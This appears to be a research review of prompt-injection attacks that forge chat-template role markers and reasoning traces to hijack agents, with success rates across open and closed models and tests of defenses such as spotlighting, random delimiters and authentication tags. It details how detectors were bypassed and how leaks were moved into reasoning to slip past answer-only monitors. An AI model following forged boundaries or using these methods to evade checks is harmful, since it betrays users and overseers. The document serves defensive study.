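Without a warning that the earlier reasoning was wrong, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.83 on addition and 0.75 on multiplication. On six word problems with one altered digit each, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao all had a rate of 1.00, while o3-mini had 0.50. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes worked through the correct steps but still gave the altered result. The warning helped only some of the models, and Kimi k1.5 and Doubao remained at 1.00 on the word problems.

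Every altered trace came from DeepSeek-R1, so the other models were adopting errors from another model's reasoning. This is consistent with the idea that forged reasoning can transfer between model families. But the samples were very small, and Cui and colleagues did not test the same wrong result presented as someone else's work. A model might trust a long, mostly correct calculation from any source, so role confusion is only one possible explanation.

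Models were more careful in a much larger experiment. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted the correct reasoning of nine open-weight models on 1,157 problems in mathematics, science and logic. They inserted material such as a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia, then let the model continue. Although this text was inside the model's genuine reasoning, where it should have had the most authority, the models recovered in most cases, often by writing "Wait" and then correcting the error. The two strongest models still reached the right answer more than 99% of the time after up to five wrong steps.

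The two experiments differ in what they leave the model to do. Cui and colleagues gave the models a finished solution with a wrong digit that was easy to miss, and the models often checked it only briefly. They resisted better when more digits were wrong. Von Recum and colleagues interrupted work that the model still had to complete, which gave it more chances to notice a mistake. Forged reasoning that ends in a decision to comply is more like the finished solution.

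Style also mattered in the larger experiment, where the most consistent drop in accuracy came from rewording a model's trace without changing its content. von Recum and colleagues found that the rewording removed expressions of doubt, and that the models then continued in the same confident style. About 15% of sentences expressed doubt before any change, compared with about 8% after the rewording. Rewording therefore made these models less likely to express doubt about their reasoning, whereas it made the models that Ye and colleagues attacked more likely to refuse. This makes it unlikely that plain wording makes models more cautious in general, though von Recum and colleagues reworded the model's reasoning, while the reworded text in Ye and colleagues' experiment was in a user message.

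A model can also catch an arithmetic error by repeating the calculation, but it can check an invented policy that permits a harmful request only if its training has taught it the real policy.

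## Comparison with models whose formats are hidden

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the chat templates of their closed models private and hide the raw reasoning traces from users. If this secrecy protects the models, forgeries should work less well on them than on open-weight models. Outside researchers have tried forgeries on closed models, but without knowing the real markers. Their results therefore measure U, the success rate without knowledge of the format, and not K, the rate with it. A high U is still informative because it limits how much knowledge of the format could add.

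### Public templates against closed models

Chang and colleagues sent GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the injected instructions they had used on open-weight models, formatted in each of seven public templates. OpenAI, xAI and Google have also released open-weight models, so the seven templates include one from each target's developer. The table gives attack success rates.

| Target and benchmark | Plain | Average of seven templates | Same developer's open template | Best template |
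|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, InjecAgent | 9.6% | 12.6% | 23.6% (gpt-oss) | 31.7% (Qwen3) |
| Grok-3, InjecAgent | 2.3% | 20.1% | 19.7% (Grok-2) | 50.9% (Gemma-3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, InjecAgent | 1.4% | 14.4% | 20.2% (Gemma-3) | 27.4% (Qwen3) |
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 6.4% | 17.7% | 40.1% (gpt-oss) | 40.1% (gpt-oss) |
| Grok-3, AgentDojo | 8.2% | 24.6% | 37.0% (Grok-2) | 37.0% (Grok-2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AgentDojo | 8.2% | 5.0% | 10.3% (Gemma-3) | 10.3% (Gemma-3) |

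A public template raised the attack success rate in 31 of the 42 combinations of model, template and benchmark. The other 11 all involved GPT-4o or Gemini. Grok-2's template cut the success rate against GPT-4o from 9.6% to 0.7% on InjecAgent, and five of the seven templates did worse than a plain instruction against Gemini in AgentDojo.

The closed models were no better than the open-weight ones at resisting other models' templates. Attacks using these templates succeeded against the six open-weight models an average of 11.3% of the time on InjecAgent and 8.5% on AgentDojo. Against the three closed models, the averages were 15.7% and 15.8%. Attacks using the open-weight models' own templates succeeded much more often, at 45.7% and 32.4%, but nobody outside the companies can run the equivalent test on a closed model.

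The developer of Grok-2 and Grok-3 released the weights of Grok-2 only. On AgentDojo, five templates from other companies succeeded 2.5% of the time against Grok-2 and 21.0% against Grok-3. The closed model was easier to attack, perhaps because a more capable model is better at recognizing a boundary in an unfamiliar format.

Chang and colleagues infer from the results that many closed models use formats similar to those of their open relatives. The evidence is fairly good for GPT-4o, since gpt-oss's template raised success on AgentDojo from 6.4% to 40.1%. For Gemini, the gain from Gemma's template on AgentDojo was within sampling error. On InjecAgent, Gemma's template worked far better on Grok-3 than on Gemini, though xAI has no obvious reason to share a format with Google. A template's success therefore doesn't reliably show that the hidden format resembles it.

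Some of these formats may not be very secret. OpenAI published a description of an early chat format, ChatML, in 2023, and Qwen uses the same start and end markers. GPT-4o could have learned to respond to such markers from public text or from OpenAI's earlier formats, even if its current template doesn't use them.

### Injected requests and genuine ones

Edelman and colleagues tested newer closed models in October 2026. They put forged text inside a tool result, imitating an answer from the assistant followed by a new request from the user.

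A model may refuse a task no matter who asks, so they divided the injection's success rate by the control rate, which is how often the model carried out the same task for the real user. A ratio of 100% means the model carried out forged requests as often as real ones. For each model, they drew more than 100 random pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task from AgentDojo's office setting. The last column below is the control rate minus the injection's success rate.

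| Model | Asked by the user | Injected | Ratio | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% | 12.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% | −1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% | 22.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% | 4.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% | 1.7 |

Claude Opus 5 had a lower injection rate than Claude Sonnet 5, but it refused most of these tasks whoever requested them and apparently did not distinguish the user's requests from forged ones. Sonnet 5 was less willing to act on a forged request than on a real one. Edelman and colleagues attribute Opus 5's ratio of just over 100% to sampling error.

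The difference in the last column also limits how much knowing the real format could help this kind of attacker. Even if the true markers made the forgery indistinguishable from the user's own message, success would rise only to the control rate, so V is at most about 2 points for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 22 for Claude Sonnet 5. These limits are subject to sampling error, and they do not cover an attacker who forges a system message or combines the forgery with a jailbreak, since either might get a model to do things it would refuse a user.

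Outsiders cannot see how these companies' servers encode text, so one of the guessed markers might have matched a real one and been encoded as a reserved identifier, though this is unlikely to have happened with three companies' models at once. Edelman and colleagues assume that the servers split the markers into ordinary tokens, which would mean the forgeries worked only through their appearance and wording. Zhan and colleagues had found that text markers were much less effective than identifiers on several open-weight models. The newer closed models may be more responsive to imitations, but the two teams also used different forgeries, which could explain the difference in results.

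### A test with ordinary tasks

The content of AgentDojo's malicious tasks can arouse suspicion, so Edelman and colleagues built a second test in which the user's task and the attacker's came from the same pool. It has 24 tasks in five settings, such as managing a calendar or a bank account. In each task, the model reads something with one tool and then acts with another. A typical task is to read the latest email and either add a meeting to the calendar or save a note, depending on what the email says. The attacker's text, hidden in what the first tool returns, asks for a different task from the pool.

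The correct result of every task is an action, and each task in a setting ends in a different one, so the final tool call shows whom the model obeyed. Some tasks, such as wiring the total of an invoice to an outside account, would be harmful if a stranger asked for them.

The attack succeeded every time on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. It succeeded 98.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5, 98.5% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 72.5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without an attack, every model made the right call more than 95% of the time.

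Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 had the lowest ratios on AgentDojo, yet they almost always failed on the ordinary tasks. Their partial resistance on AgentDojo was probably because the requests themselves looked suspicious, which made the models more cautious when anything else about the message seemed odd. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed some resistance on the ordinary tasks but almost none on AgentDojo.

### The assumption about unescaped text

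These results depend on Edelman and colleagues' generous assumption that the attacker can put any characters into a tool result. Real tools often return structured data and escape the text inside it, replacing characters such as quotation marks and line breaks with codes so that the text cannot appear to end its field. AgentDojo does this by default with YAML, a common data format, so the high ratios are not comparable with ordinary AgentDojo scores.

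Edelman and colleagues repeated the test on two models with stricter formats. With AgentDojo's default YAML output, the ratio was 86.6% for GPT-5.4 (95% CI 76.7–95.9%), but the attack did not work on Claude Opus 5. With JSON output, in which quotation marks and line breaks were escaped, the ratio was 82.6% for GPT-5.4 (95% CI 74.6–90.4%) and 83.6% for Opus 5 (95% CI 75.6–91.8%).

Escaping weakened the attack but stopped it only for Opus 5 with YAML, and it is unclear why. An attacker who knew how a particular tool formats its results could presumably have adapted the attack to that format, which suggests that knowing the tool's output format may sometimes matter more than knowing the model's chat template.

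### "Who Said What"

Edelman and colleagues devised a test called "Who Said What" to find out what closed models rely on when they decide who wrote something. They give a model a finished conversation, choose a few words that occur in it only once, and ask the model to answer yes or no to whether the message containing those words was a tool result. The model does not have to carry out any task, so its willingness to help does not affect the score.

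One version of the test uses misleading content. Edelman and colleagues merged several consecutive messages from a real agent's conversation into one message, removing the boundaries between them. They then asked who wrote a passage in the middle that had originally come from someone else. A model will name the original author if it goes by style and meaning, but the sender of the merged message if it follows the real markers.

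The other version uses fake structure, with fake markers around the passage in question. Every message is random web text, so its content gives no hint about the sender. For each model, Edelman and colleagues tried a range of fake marker styles and reported the most effective. A real attacker who didn't know the format but had several attempts would do something similar.

Both versions often fooled the models, though which worked better depended on the model. Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but fake structure did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with fake structure. Edelman and colleagues think forgeries work so well on agents because they combine the two, so a model that resists one cue can still be fooled by the other.

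The contrast between the models is tentative because the results changed with the exact wording of the question. Edelman and colleagues do not claim that any model uses the same mixture of cues in every situation. The test still shows that a closed model can accept a boundary made of guessed markers even when nothing in the text supports that boundary.

They also used the test to see what happens when a developer trains against only one kind of forgery. Before this training, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B answered wrongly every time in both versions. After training on misleading content, it answered correctly every time on new examples of that kind, 36.2% of the time on six styles of fake marker from outside Qwen's format, and still never on text copies of Qwen's own markers. When it was trained on fake markers instead, it resisted all of them but was still misled by the misleading content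 every time.

Before the training, knowing Qwen's format gave an attacker no advantage in this test, because any of the fake markers worked. Afterward, an attacker who chose one of the other six styles at random would have succeeded 63.8% of the time, compared with 100% for one who knew the real markers. V rose from zero to about 36 points for a single attempt. The training mainly improved resistance to a few of the six styles, so an attacker with more attempts could probably have found one that still worked. Partial training against forgeries can therefore make knowing the native format more useful to an attacker. Closed models have presumably had a lot of training against forgeries, but outsiders cannot check whether it had this effect without the real templates.

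### Forged reasoning against hidden reasoning

A company that hides reasoning traces also withholds examples of the style a forger would imitate. OpenAI's o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models allow a fairly close comparison, because OpenAI taught all three to reason through its safety rules before answering but lets people read the raw traces only for gpt-oss. Ye and colleagues found that forged reasoning got harmful answers from all three more than 80% of the time. Hidden traces did not protect o4-mini, even though it had done clearly better than gpt-oss in OpenAI's tests of how models handle conflicting messages.

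The same attack succeeded less often on the three GPT-5 models, between 17% and 52% of the time across GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions. These models hide their reasoning, but so does o4-mini, so secrecy alone cannot explain the improvement. Ye and colleagues mention that OpenAI gave the GPT-5 series further safety mechanisms, including rule-based checks on its reasoning.

The forgeries may also have imitated some models less well than others. Nobody has measured how closely the shared style samples that Ye and colleagues used match GPT-5's real traces. If the match was poor, an attacker with real traces might have done better, and secrecy would have provided some of the protection. But the neutral rewrites did much worse than the forgeries on the closed models too, so the imitation must have been good enough to have a strong effect.

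The gap between the families disappeared when the models worked as agents. In the file-upload test by Ye and colleagues, forged reasoning succeeded more than half the time on every model, open or closed, even though the user had warned the model about malicious commands in the page. OpenAI's further safety measures for GPT-5 seem to have helped more against harmful questions than against agent hijacking.

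### Why developers hide reasoning traces

Companies have given several reasons for hiding reasoning, and protection from forgery is not prominent among them. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced its first reasoning model, o1, gives monitoring as the main reason. OpenAI wanted to read the traces for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating a user. It argued that this requires the model to be free to write what it "thinks", without training that makes the traces polite or compliant with policy. But OpenAI did not want to show users traces produced without that training. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and acknowledged that hiding the traces had disadvantages.

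OpenAI still makes the argument about monitoring in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which says that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective for catching misbehavior than watching only its actions and answers. This argument supports leaving the traces unaltered, but it supports hiding them only if showing them would lead the developer to clean them up.

Anthropic and Google emphasize distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page about changes made in 2026, describes campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts to collect Claude's reasoning. Anthropic warns that a model trained this way can acquire dangerous capabilities without Anthropic's safeguards. It adds that reasoning can contain private information, which encryption hides when somebody shares or leaks a transcript. Google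 (2026) calls such extraction a type of corporate espionage and reports frequent attempts by private companies around the world.

Neither OpenAI's 2024 announcement nor Anthropic's help page mentions attackers who imitate a model's reasoning. A policy designed to stop distillation may not do much to stop forgery, which requires far less text. A competitor distilling a model needs its reasoning on a huge range of problems, while Ye and colleagues needed a few examples to forge it.

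### What users could see in 2026

By late 2026, all three companies gave users at most summaries of their models' reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, says that no setting returns the raw reasoning. A different model writes the summary, and Anthropic's newer models return no reasoning text by default. The server sends an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer's software sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. Some models may also refuse to repeat their reasoning in the answer.

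OpenAI likewise offers developers a summary of its closed models' reasoning. In a thread on its forum called *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a developer asked why the API still had a field for raw reasoning text, and learned that gpt-oss gives full access to its reasoning. Google says it typically summarizes Gemini's traces before users see them.

Companies used to disclose more of their models' reasoning. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning and that Anthropic switched to summaries with Claude 4. OpenAI published several of o1-preview's traces in its 2024 announcement. Anyone who saved these traces has genuine samples of an earlier model's style. The style may have changed since, although the classifier study by Lee and colleagues found that related models were the easiest to mistake for each other.

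### How hidden reasoning gets out

Closed models have also leaked reasoning they were supposed to hide, and Ye and colleagues got their style samples from these models that way. Anthropic acknowledges that users could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning, and it changed its API in 2026 to prevent this.

The change applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but on Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 it applies only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because most of the abuse came from them. That makes sense against distillers, who keep opening accounts to replace banned ones, but it is less useful against someone with one old account who wants a few traces.

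Google describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, apparently to copy its abilities in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognized the attack in real time and protected the traces. A hypothetical defense that stopped 99.9% of 100,000 such attempts would still let 100 traces through. Those would be enough to learn a style, though of little use for training a competing model.

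Small parts of a hidden format can leak without an attack. Anthropic warns developers that Claude Opus 5 occasionally includes internal tags in its visible output when its reasoning is turned off. One such tag would give anyone trying to work out the chat template a better starting point than a random guess, though it would not reveal the whole template.

Hidden reasoning styles are hard to keep secret for long. Encrypting or summarizing the reasoning makes samples harder to get, and may prevent an attacker from getting good ones for the newest models.

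### Other differences between open and closed models

Closed models differ from open-weight ones in more than their hidden formats. They are often larger and have had different safety training, and the company can filter their inputs and outputs. Someone who downloads gpt-oss gets none of those filters. Companies also update closed models and their filters without notice, so a result may not hold a month later.

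A public competition shows how much these other factors can matter. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. The success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both companies hide their formats, so secrecy cannot explain this 17-fold difference.

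The competition's organizers published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. The organizers released these attacks because they did not transfer, so the set cannot be used to estimate how often attacks developed on open models work on closed ones. Other strategies in the same competition worked on several families of models and on 21 of the 41 tasks.

Attackers can also be better prepared for some models than for others. Beam's developers had the security company Gray Swan test their model with an automated attacker that writes an injection for each of 85 recorded agent sessions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns against simple comparisons between models because the attacker had trained against Claude. An attack developed on one closed model may be tuned to that model's behavior, whether or not anyone knows its template.

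Most of these confounds favor the closed models. Better training and filters lower the success rate whether or not the format is secret, so a low rate on a closed model is weak evidence that secrecy works. High rates are more informative. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had hidden formats and recent safety training, but they treated forged requests almost exactly like real ones.

The companies could measure V directly, since they know their own templates. One team of testers would attack a model using its real template and reasoning traces, and another would use only what the public can see.

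## Tests of filtering and randomizing formats

Operators have four main ways to try to stop outsiders from exploiting a model's format. They can conceal which model they run, delete known role markers from incoming text, surround untrusted text with unpredictable delimiters, or retrain the model on private markers. These options differ in what they keep secret and for how long.

| Measure | What stays secret | For how long |
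|---|---|---|
| Concealing the model's name | Which public format the model uses | Until somebody learns or guesses the name |
| Deleting known markers | Nothing | Does not apply |
| Random delimiters | The string around one piece of text | One request, if the server draws a new string each time |
| Private markers | The model's own role markers | Until they leak, after which only retraining restores secrecy |

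### Concealing the model's name

Illendula and colleagues recommend hiding the model's name to make it harder for an attacker to collect its reasoning traces in advance. They also found that results on one model poorly predicted results on another, so an attack prepared for the wrong model may fail.

Concealment gives little protection against forged role markers, because an attacker can put the markers of every likely model into one document, as Chang and colleagues did.

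Hiding which model is in use is probably more useful against forged reasoning than against forged role markers. A role marker is a few characters long, but a trace can run to several paragraphs, so a document with traces from many models would be long and conspicuous. In the two-model comparison by Illendula and colleagues, not knowing the target reduced the attack's effectiveness by 0 to 19 percentage points, depending on the task and on which traces the attacker had collected.

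The choice of model made a larger difference, since MiniMax-M2.5 followed forged reasoning far more often than GLM-5.2. Illendula and colleagues recommend treating model selection as a security decision. Operators can also conceal the model's name with little effort, but they should expect it to become known eventually.

### Deleting known markers

If a filter deletes every role marker from a web page, a forged message becomes a plain injected instruction. Chang and colleagues expected operators to try this, so they tested whether damaged markers, which a simple filter would miss, still work. They removed, replaced or inserted 10% of the template's characters at random and attacked Qwen3, gpt-oss and Llama-4 in AgentDojo, with five random versions of each edit. Every version succeeded more often than the same attack without markers. Inserting characters generally weakened single-template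 attacks the least, while mixtures of templates often worked best when characters were removed.

They conclude that filters based on fixed rules are not enough, but they never ran a filter on the damaged text. Some markers must have survived intact. If each character has a 10% chance of being edited, a twelve-character marker such as Qwen3's start marker stays unchanged with probability 0.9¹², or about 28%. A filter would have deleted those intact copies, so the measured success rates may overstate how often the attack would succeed against a filter. The edits also have to be light, because replacing the markers with Unicode lookalikes removed nearly all of their effect.

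It also matters whether a filter runs before or after the tokenizer. Yang and colleagues found that tokenizers converted some altered markers into reserved identifiers, and a filter that looks for exact strings beforehand could miss these markers.

Some applications alter markers as a side effect of other processing. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) examines a templating engine that escapes HTML characters in its double-brace form. This replaces angle brackets with codes, which would break up Qwen's markers. It leaves square brackets and ordinary words unchanged, so it would not protect a model whose format uses those.

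Illendula and colleagues argue that deleting reasoning markers is an unreliable defense because forged reasoning can work without them. In their customer-database test, deleting the markers helped on GLM-5.3-Flash but made no clear difference on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. They add that deleting markers can move a leak from the answer into the reasoning, where a monitor that reads only answers would miss it.

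Their figures support this for one model but not for another. On Qwen3.8-27B, leaks that appeared only in the reasoning rose from about 18 to 33 per 1,000 runs when the markers were absent, even though total leaks fell from 135 to 98. On GLM-5.3-Flash, such leaks fell from about 19 to 11, though they became a larger share of the total.

Deleting markers would have helped more in the agent experiment, where MiniMax's own traces worked about five times as often with markers as without. So a filter is worth having on some models, but it can't be the only defense.

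### Detectors and warnings

Chang and colleagues also tested five ready-made defenses on Qwen3 and Grok-3. Two were detectors, separate programs that look for injections and block suspicious tool results. The other three were a warning in the prompt, delimiters around tool results, and repetition of the user's request.

Both detectors lowered the success rate of every attack. The fake conversation got past them more often with plain speaker labels than with forged markers, which suggests that the detectors react more to the markers than to the persuasion. An attacker facing such a detector may succeed more often without the model's format. The detectors also blocked whole tool results, which often left the agent unable to finish the user's task.

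With each of the other three defenses in place, forged markers and fake conversations still succeeded more often than a plain injection did with no defense. An attacker can therefore more than offset any protection these defenses give by forging a format. The comparison does not show how much the defenses helped, because it changes both the attack and the defense.

### Spotlighting

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) proposed three ways to make untrusted text easier for a model to recognize. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the document and tells the model not to obey anything in between. Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words. Encoding converts the whole document into a form such as base64, which represents text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols.

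Hines and colleagues tested these methods on GPT-4 and two older OpenAI models with 1,000 documents that told the model to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized the documents, delimiting cut the attack success rate roughly in half, from about 60%. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to 0.0%. When the model answered questions about the documents, the rate was 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding. But GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse on ordinary tasks when it had to decode the text, so Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for more capable models.

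"Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting" advises against delimiting because an attacker who learns the symbols can copy them. For datamarking, it suggests drawing a new random marker before each request and placing it at random points in the text. The paper gives the probability that an attacker guesses such a marker, but it reports no tests of random markers.

Datamarking may work for reasons other than secrecy. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a version that inserted a marker every eight characters in an email, and found that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected command, which made the model less likely to recognize the text as a command. A publicly known marker could break up the tokens in the same way.

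Later results for delimiting were much worse. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) found in *Indirect Prompt Injections* that spotlighting lowered the attack success rate on GPT-4o in AgentDojo only from 57.7% to 41.7%. On Agent Security Bench, the rate was 68.8% without it and 71.2% with it.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, then attacked spotlighting adaptively. A language model repeatedly rewrote an injection, and an automated search kept the most successful versions. The benchmark's standard attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the search succeeded more than 95%. People in an online competition found another 265 successful attacks.

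These results do not directly test random delimiters. *RAISED* (2026) describes AgentDojo's version of spotlighting, which puts the same pair of symbols around every tool result. Random delimiters would stop an attacker from copying that pair. However, Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference in the kinds of attack that worked with and without prompt-based defenses such as spotlighting. One common approach was to present the malicious task as a step that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, which does not require forging delimiters.

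### Polymorphic prompts

*To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) tested delimiters that change between requests. Its method, polymorphic prompt assembling, picks a pair of separators at random from a list for each request. It places the user's text between them and tells the model to ignore any instructions there.

They calculate the chance that an attacker who knows the list gets through with one guess as

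P = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × p

where n is the number of separator pairs and p is the average success rate of an attack that guesses wrong. They assume that a correct guess always succeeds. With 100 pairs and p = 5%, P is 5.95%. An attacker who doesn't know the list has only the second term, so knowing it is worth 1/n, or one percentage point in this example. A longer list reduces that advantage, but it cannot bring P below p.

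The formula also assumes one guess per attempt. An attacker might instead include every separator from a public list in one message, much as Chang and colleagues mixed chat templates.

Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues used an automated search to produce 84 separators with low values of p. Long rows of ordinary symbols with labels such as "BEGIN" worked best, while emoji separators never brought p below 10%. The researchers then ran 1,200 attack texts five times each on four models that were supposed to summarize the user's text. The attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time on GPT-3.5, 1.9% on GPT-4, 4.3% on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% on Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers do not report how often the same texts succeeded without the defense, so the reduction is unknown.

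Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues compared five ways of explaining the separators to GPT-3.5 in the system message, using the same list of separators each time. The attack success rate ranged from 21.2% to 94.6%, depending on the wording. An unpredictable separator evidently gives little protection if the system message explains it poorly. They left adaptive attacks to future work.

### A new separator for each request

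*Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* replaces the list with a separator that the server computes for each request from the time, the session and a random number. One attack, which combined altered spelling with urgent language, succeeded against Llama-3.3-70B in 88 of 100 attempts with the old list and 38 of 100 with the new separators. Against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 45 and 38, a difference within sampling error.

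Secrecy is unlikely to explain the improvement on Llama. The attack was a fixed text written without reference to the separators, so making them harder to predict did not weaken it. The new separators also looked different, since each combined equals signs, a "BEGIN" or "END" label and a random string. An experimenter could separate the two effects by using the same random string in every request. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from the separators' appearance.

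The test gives better evidence about leaks. With either method, the model repeated the separator every time a message asked it to. Using a new separator for each request limits the harm, because a leaked one expires with its request, while one from the old list might be protecting a later request. This protection could fail if an agent uses one separator for a whole task. A web page might get the agent to send the separator to the attacker, who could then put it in another page that the agent reads later. To prevent this, the server would need to use a new separator for each tool result.

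### Authentication tags

*FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also puts secret tags in the model's output. For each request, the server creates five tags with a keyed hash function, so they can't be predicted without the key. Two mark the user's instruction and the outside text. The other three mark the model's reasoning, its answer to the user and its answers to anyone else. If the model responds to an injected instruction, it should put that response in the last section. An ordinary program then keeps only the section tagged as the answer to the user.

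The tests of this defense used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with injected instructions to provide a web address, answer an unrelated question or perform a classification. Without a defense, the strongest standard attack succeeded 60% to 98% of the time. With the tags, it succeeded at most 4% of the time on Llama and never on GPT-3.5.

In the adaptive attack, the attacker knew the design but not the current tags. The attacker used made-up tags in the injection to imitate a boundary and asked the model to put its response in the authorized section. This succeeded 26% to 34% of the time on Llama and never on GPT-3.5. On InjecAgent, it failed every time on both models. On Llama, an attacker who didn't know the secret tag could thus often get the model to use it. The program that checks the output can confirm that the tag is correct, but not whose instruction the model followed.

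On GPT-3.5, the adaptive attack succeeded 6% to 18% of the time when the defense used the output rules without authentication tags, and 34% to 56% of the time when it used the tags without the rules. Only the full defense, with both, reduced the success rate to zero.

Wang, Wu and colleagues also tried the adaptive approach on a simpler defense that only separates outside text from the instructions. The attacker made false boundaries from new random strings, which had almost no chance of matching the real ones. The attack succeeded 64% to 93% of the time on Llama and 69% to 100% on GPT-3.5, about as well as or better than the strongest standard attack on an undefended model. A false boundary therefore did not have to match the real one exactly to work on these models.

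The full system made ordinary answers worse. A language model graded the answers out of 10, and Llama's average fell from 8.31 without the defense to 6.73 with it, while GPT-3.5's fell from 7.94 to 6.91. Both models are old, and a newer one might follow the output rules more reliably, but we can't tell from these results.

### What a fresh marker protects

If the server draws a new 96-bit marker after an agent has fetched a web page, the page can contain the correct closing marker only through an extremely unlikely guess. This makes 1/n practically zero in the formula for polymorphic prompts, but randomness does not reduce p, the success rate of attacks without the correct marker. The attacker can still use an approximate boundary, ask the model to use the secret, or persuade the model without forging a boundary.

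Nasr and colleagues found the same weakness in two detectors that rely on information hidden from attackers. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection, and treats failure to repeat it as a sign of injection. Nasr and colleagues got past it without needing the key, by redefining the task inside the text.

MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a hidden substitute. If some of the same tool calls appear in both runs, it flags the tool results as containing an injection. Even without knowledge of the defense, the automated search succeeded 76% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B. Full knowledge raised the success rate to 95%.

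A fresh marker also doesn't change the style of the text it surrounds, so a model could still treat forged reasoning inside it as reasoning, as Ye and colleagues found with genuine user markers. The original tests of spotlighting, polymorphic prompts and FATH did not include imitations of a model's reasoning, so they don't measure how well these defenses handle that attack.

### Private role markers

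All these methods add delimiters inside a message and leave the model's own role markers unchanged. A search found no 2026 test that randomizes role or reasoning markers.

A developer could train a model on private markers and keep both the weights and the template secret. Wang, Wu and colleagues mention a similar earlier defense, which replaced standard delimiters with special tokens that attackers could not see. They describe it as effective but expensive to train. Private markers would stop attackers from copying a public template exactly, but the model might still respond to older markers or lookalikes. Edelman and colleagues showed that ordinary training does not ensure that a model relies only on the real markers.

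The closest adaptive tests are of two models trained to separate instructions from data, though neither depended on a secret format. Nasr and colleagues attacked one of them, StruQ, by training another language model to write injections. The injections succeeded in every case they tried, mostly by imitating a system message. In the StruQ example they published, the imitation used an ordinary label and plain sentences, so hiding the real markers would not have stopped it. Their automated search also succeeded 96% of the time against the other model, MetaSecAlign, whose developers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's standard attacks.

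### The cost of leaving the trained format

An operator could also change a released model's markers without retraining it, but this might weaken its refusals. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *ChatBug* with 520 harmful requests. They sent each request in the model's usual template, in another model's template (OpenAI's ChatML or the simple template of a model called Vicuna), and with no markers. The table gives the share of responses without a known refusal phrase.

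| Model | Usual template | No markers | ChatML | Vicuna's template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5.6% | 90.6% | 52.3% | (its own) |
| Mistral-7B | 24.0% | 65.2% | 12.9% | 10.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.4% | 17.1% | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.1% | 65.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.6% | 86.5% | not tested | 86.2% |

Removing the markers weakened refusals on every model. Because this measure also counts nonsensical answers as successes, Jiang and colleagues also used a separate safety model to classify the responses. The share classed as harmful rose from 0% with the usual template to 50.0% without markers for Llama-3, and from 3.7% to 40.4% for Vicuna.

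Substituting a different template had much less effect on Llama-3, and Mistral refused more often with either substitute than with its own template. Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety training can transfer between templates. But the substitutes greatly weakened refusals on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, so an operator cannot assume that safety training will transfer. Both substitutes were real chat formats with recognizable roles. A meaningless random string might work less well, because the model would not have been trained on it.

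Training can reduce this risk. Jiang and colleagues trained Vicuna on harmful requests in altered formats. After five passes through the data, the model still failed to refuse 35.3% of requests in ChatML. After twenty, it refused every request, whether in ChatML or without markers. Its score on a 10-point test of general conversation, where 1 is the lowest score, fell from 6.28 to 6.02.

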